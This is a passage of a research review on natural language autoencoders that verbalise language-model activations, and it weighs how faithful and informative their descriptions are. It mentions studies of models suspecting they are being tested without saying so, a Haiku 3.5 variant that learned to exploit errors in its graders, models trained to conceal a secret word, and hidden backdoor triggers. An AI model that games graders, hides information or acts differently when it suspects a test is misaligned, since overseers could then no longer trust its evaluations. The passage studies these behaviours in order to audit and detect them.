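To test whether a description has anything to do with the model's behaviour, researchers can edit it and turn the edit into a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", put both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results. They then added that difference to the model's activation at the line break:

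$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but consistently changed it in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used the layer that earlier work had linked to planning the rhyme.

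The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made the model more likely to say it. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of an activation from the system prompt. Steering with the difference made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than steering with a random vector. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to appear at all through Anthropic's public interface.

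### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies a state, not that the text correctly describes what the state does. They imagine a description that makes two claims, that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can recover the state from the first claim alone, deleting the second won't change the score, and replacing it with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class might not either.

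If the second part affects the reconstruction, it earns credit for bringing the vector closer to the original, whether or not it is true. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up, where a witness's description may identify a suspect without revealing anything about what he did that night.

They argue that the deletion experiment supports them. If the score measured truth, all false claims should do equally badly. But related false claims helped more than unrelated ones, as expected if only closeness mattered. The deleted claims were also all about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what the model was doing.

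Denamganaï proves a related point about words and their meanings. Suppose a rule $\sigma$ swaps "rewarded" and "penalised" wherever they appear. Apply it to everything the verbaliser writes, then undo it before the reconstructor reads the text:

$$(AR\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ AV) = AR\circ AV$$

The two changes cancel out, so every reconstruction and every score stays the same. But a person reading the new descriptions learns the opposite of what the original ones meant. So even a perfect FVE can't guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

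The proof doesn't show that trained pairs develop private codes, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small pairs on artificial texts whose contents he controlled. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording that a separately trained reconstructor largely ignored. Denamganaï made a similar comparison using publicly released pairs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the verbaliser's own reconstructor was no better than an outside one at using descriptions to tell true accounts from false ones. For Gemma-3-12B, the verbaliser's own reconstructor was about 12 percentage points better on the original wording. Private codes may make some descriptions harder to read, but they don't seem to explain most of the false claims.

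The edits to the rabbit and reward descriptions are the best reply to Šekrst and Geld. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" changed the model's choices, so the word mattered. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but they point out that the evidence comes from steering the model and observing its behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. The score would have been just as high for a misleading word that identified the same state.

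They also argue that the steering links the state to the choice of number but doesn't show that the state is a belief about rewards. It might represent an instruction, or just a tendency towards certain outputs, and steering would have the same effect on either. This seems right, though it applies to most steering experiments, not just those involving NLAs.

Cases where researchers don't know which behaviour to look for are harder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations to check whether the model suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions mentioned this suspicion for more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never expressed it in writing. The rate of these mentions changed as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing, and it tended to fall when they made the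 prompts more realistic.

These checks show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state registering artificial-looking prompts would produce the same results. The checks are therefore enough for an auditor who only wants to know which tests look artificial, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model believes it is being tested.

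### When the transcript is enough

A description may be accurate because the verbaliser decoded the activation well, or because it could be guessed from the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by giving the verbaliser the input text and the question, but no activations. On existing benchmarks, the activations seemed to add nothing beyond what the text provided. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on their own evaluations too, so they use those evaluations only to compare one NLA with another.

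Denamganaï sets out the limit in terms of mutual information. If the transcript $T$ settles whether a claim is true, and $Y$ is the answer, then

$$I(Y;Z)\le I(Y;h)\le I(Y;T)$$

where $h$ is the activation and $Z$ is its description. The activation comes from the transcript and the description comes from the activation, so neither step can add information about $Y$.

To test how much information NLA descriptions preserve, Denamganaï built sets of short accounts of real conversations. Each set contained one true account and up to eight versions with one or two claims changed. A language model had to pick the true account using either the transcript or an NLA description. In some sets, the wording of the accounts alone revealed the answer, so Denamganaï measured how much of the gap between the score from wording alone and a perfect score each source closed. The transcript closed 99.7% of the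 gap. Descriptions closed 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and 26% for Gemma-3-12B, although they were usually enough to identify the conversation they came from.

An activation oracle did no better, closing 19% of the gap for Gemma. But Denamganaï gave it only the general request "Describe this text", at a layer the oracle had not been trained on, so the result is weak evidence of how well oracles answer the specific questions they are built for.

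Much of the detail may be missing from the activation itself. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims in Qwen2.5-7B descriptions to a false alternative, and the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. That figure is a minimum, because the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Probes also recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject. The warm start trains the verbaliser to write specific sentences, so when a single activation holds only the gist, the verbaliser probably fills in the rest, like the witness who names an eye colour he never noticed.

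The line-ups test only what can be determined from the transcript, but an NLA would be most valuable for facts that can't be. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether descriptions showed that a hint had caused a model's answer. A probe could find this information in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a language model reading them could recover little about its influence. Bazzani and Mossing cite a similar result from Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLA descriptions gave no advantage over the transcript alone in predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

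Bazzani and Mossing got more encouraging results when they had Qwen3-8B guess a writer's age group, native language or historical period. Under almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. The descriptions seem to have revealed information that was in the model's activations but that it could not use when answering from the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was even more accurate from the text alone, so a more capable model could have found the same information without an NLA.

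*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests vectors that didn't come from any text, made by adding and subtracting the activations for single words. For example, *king* − *man* + *woman* should give something like *queen*. At the best position, the descriptions named the expected word 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. In cases where the description of *woman* alone would never have included *queen*, the description of the combined vector still did 77–82% of the time.

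They also studied models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. When they subtracted the original model's activation from the concealing model's and described the difference, the description revealed the secret in most cases. These results are good evidence that the words depend on the activation. But the tests check only whether the right word appears somewhere, so a description could pass and still be mostly false.

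Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success closer to real use. They had AI agents investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that had secretly learned to exploit errors in how other models graded it. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without seeing the training data. However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained what the agents were looking for, and the crucial words may not have come from the activation alone. This is fine for an auditor, who can always start from the model under investigation.

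### Attempts to reduce invention

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the verbaliser for true claims and penalised it for false ones throughout training. It made fewer false claims, but largely because its descriptions became vaguer. For example, one source text announced an event run by a Korean language programme and mentioned Cornell gift cards. The standard description wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The new description called it an "academic event or presentation", probably at a university. This is less likely to be wrong, but it leaves out most of what a reader would want to know.

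Adding the reward only for a short period at the end of training worked better, making claims about the text substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer. However, the judge checked claims only against the text and its likely continuations, so claims about the model's inner state did not affect the reward. Training can therefore make the claims about the text more accurate, and the whole description more convincing, without improving the claims about the inner state, which only an NLA could provide.

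Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, split the task between two models. One tries to recover the original text from an activation, and the other answers questions using only the recovered text. To train the first model, they sampled eight attempts for each activation, scored them for gist, details, and matching names and numbers, and trained the model to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

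On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the version that used a small Qwen model to recover the text scored 0.63 on questions about the gist, compared with 0.38 for an activation oracle and 0.45 for the best other method. On questions about details, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.47 and 0.53. The method also invented patients' names far less often on clinical summaries, a kind of text it had not been trained on.

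Some of the gain may be an artefact, because the language model that scored the answers had also provided the training rewards. More than a third of the recovered texts consisted largely of repeated phrases, compared with under 2% before this training. The source texts were at most 64 tokens long. Separating the two steps lets a reader see whether an error arose in recovering the text or in answering the question. But the target is always the text the model read, so the method can't be used to check what the model was doing with that text.

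Dingeto trains the target model rather than the verbaliser, so that the model's activations keep chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read. On the artificial texts, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on real text, they did so in about 45% of cases, compared with almost none without Dingeto's training. Like the counterfactual reflection training of Claude Haiku 4.5, this improves the report by changing the state. It works only for facts chosen beforehand, so it can't reveal states that nobody thought to look for.

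### Contents that may not fit into words

Some information in an activation may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model may be unable to name its own trigger even though other methods can detect it. The researchers don't know whether an NLA would miss such a trigger.

FVE can understate how much of an activation can be put into words. If the score is 0.7, the missing 30% of the variance may include facts the verbaliser left out to save space and facts it stated but the reconstructor misread. FVE also kept rising with more training, even though the activations didn't become any easier to describe.

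The 70% score is also a poor measure of what the words contain. From "This is a baking recipe", a reconstructor can infer that the text probably includes an oven temperature, so the temperature may raise the score even though the description never mentions it.

Variance also doesn't measure how much the differences between activations matter to the model. For example, the J-space part of a concept's vector held little of the variance but had a large effect on the model's answers. A description could therefore miss a small but important part of an activation and barely lower the FVE. The Opus 4.6 pair had the lowest FVE of the three Claude pairs but did best on four of the five evaluations.

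Bazzani and Mossing found that improving the reconstruction can remove useful information from the descriptions. During the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, the descriptions became better at showing how a model had solved a maths problem or when an author had written a book. They then became worse, although the reconstructions continued to improve. The lost information could be put into words, since earlier descriptions of the same activations had included it. The verbaliser had probably replaced it with something that helped the reconstructor more.

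A better way to look for unverbalisable content is to find information in an activation by other means, then try hard to get a verbaliser to describe it. One candidate is the influence of a hint. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments with Qwen3-8B, none of the improved methods made descriptions more informative about this influence, and they suspect that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe found such information in Qwen2.5-7B just before the model wrote its answer. Bazzani and Mossing took their activations earlier, at the mark that served as the hint, so those activations may have contained less of this information.
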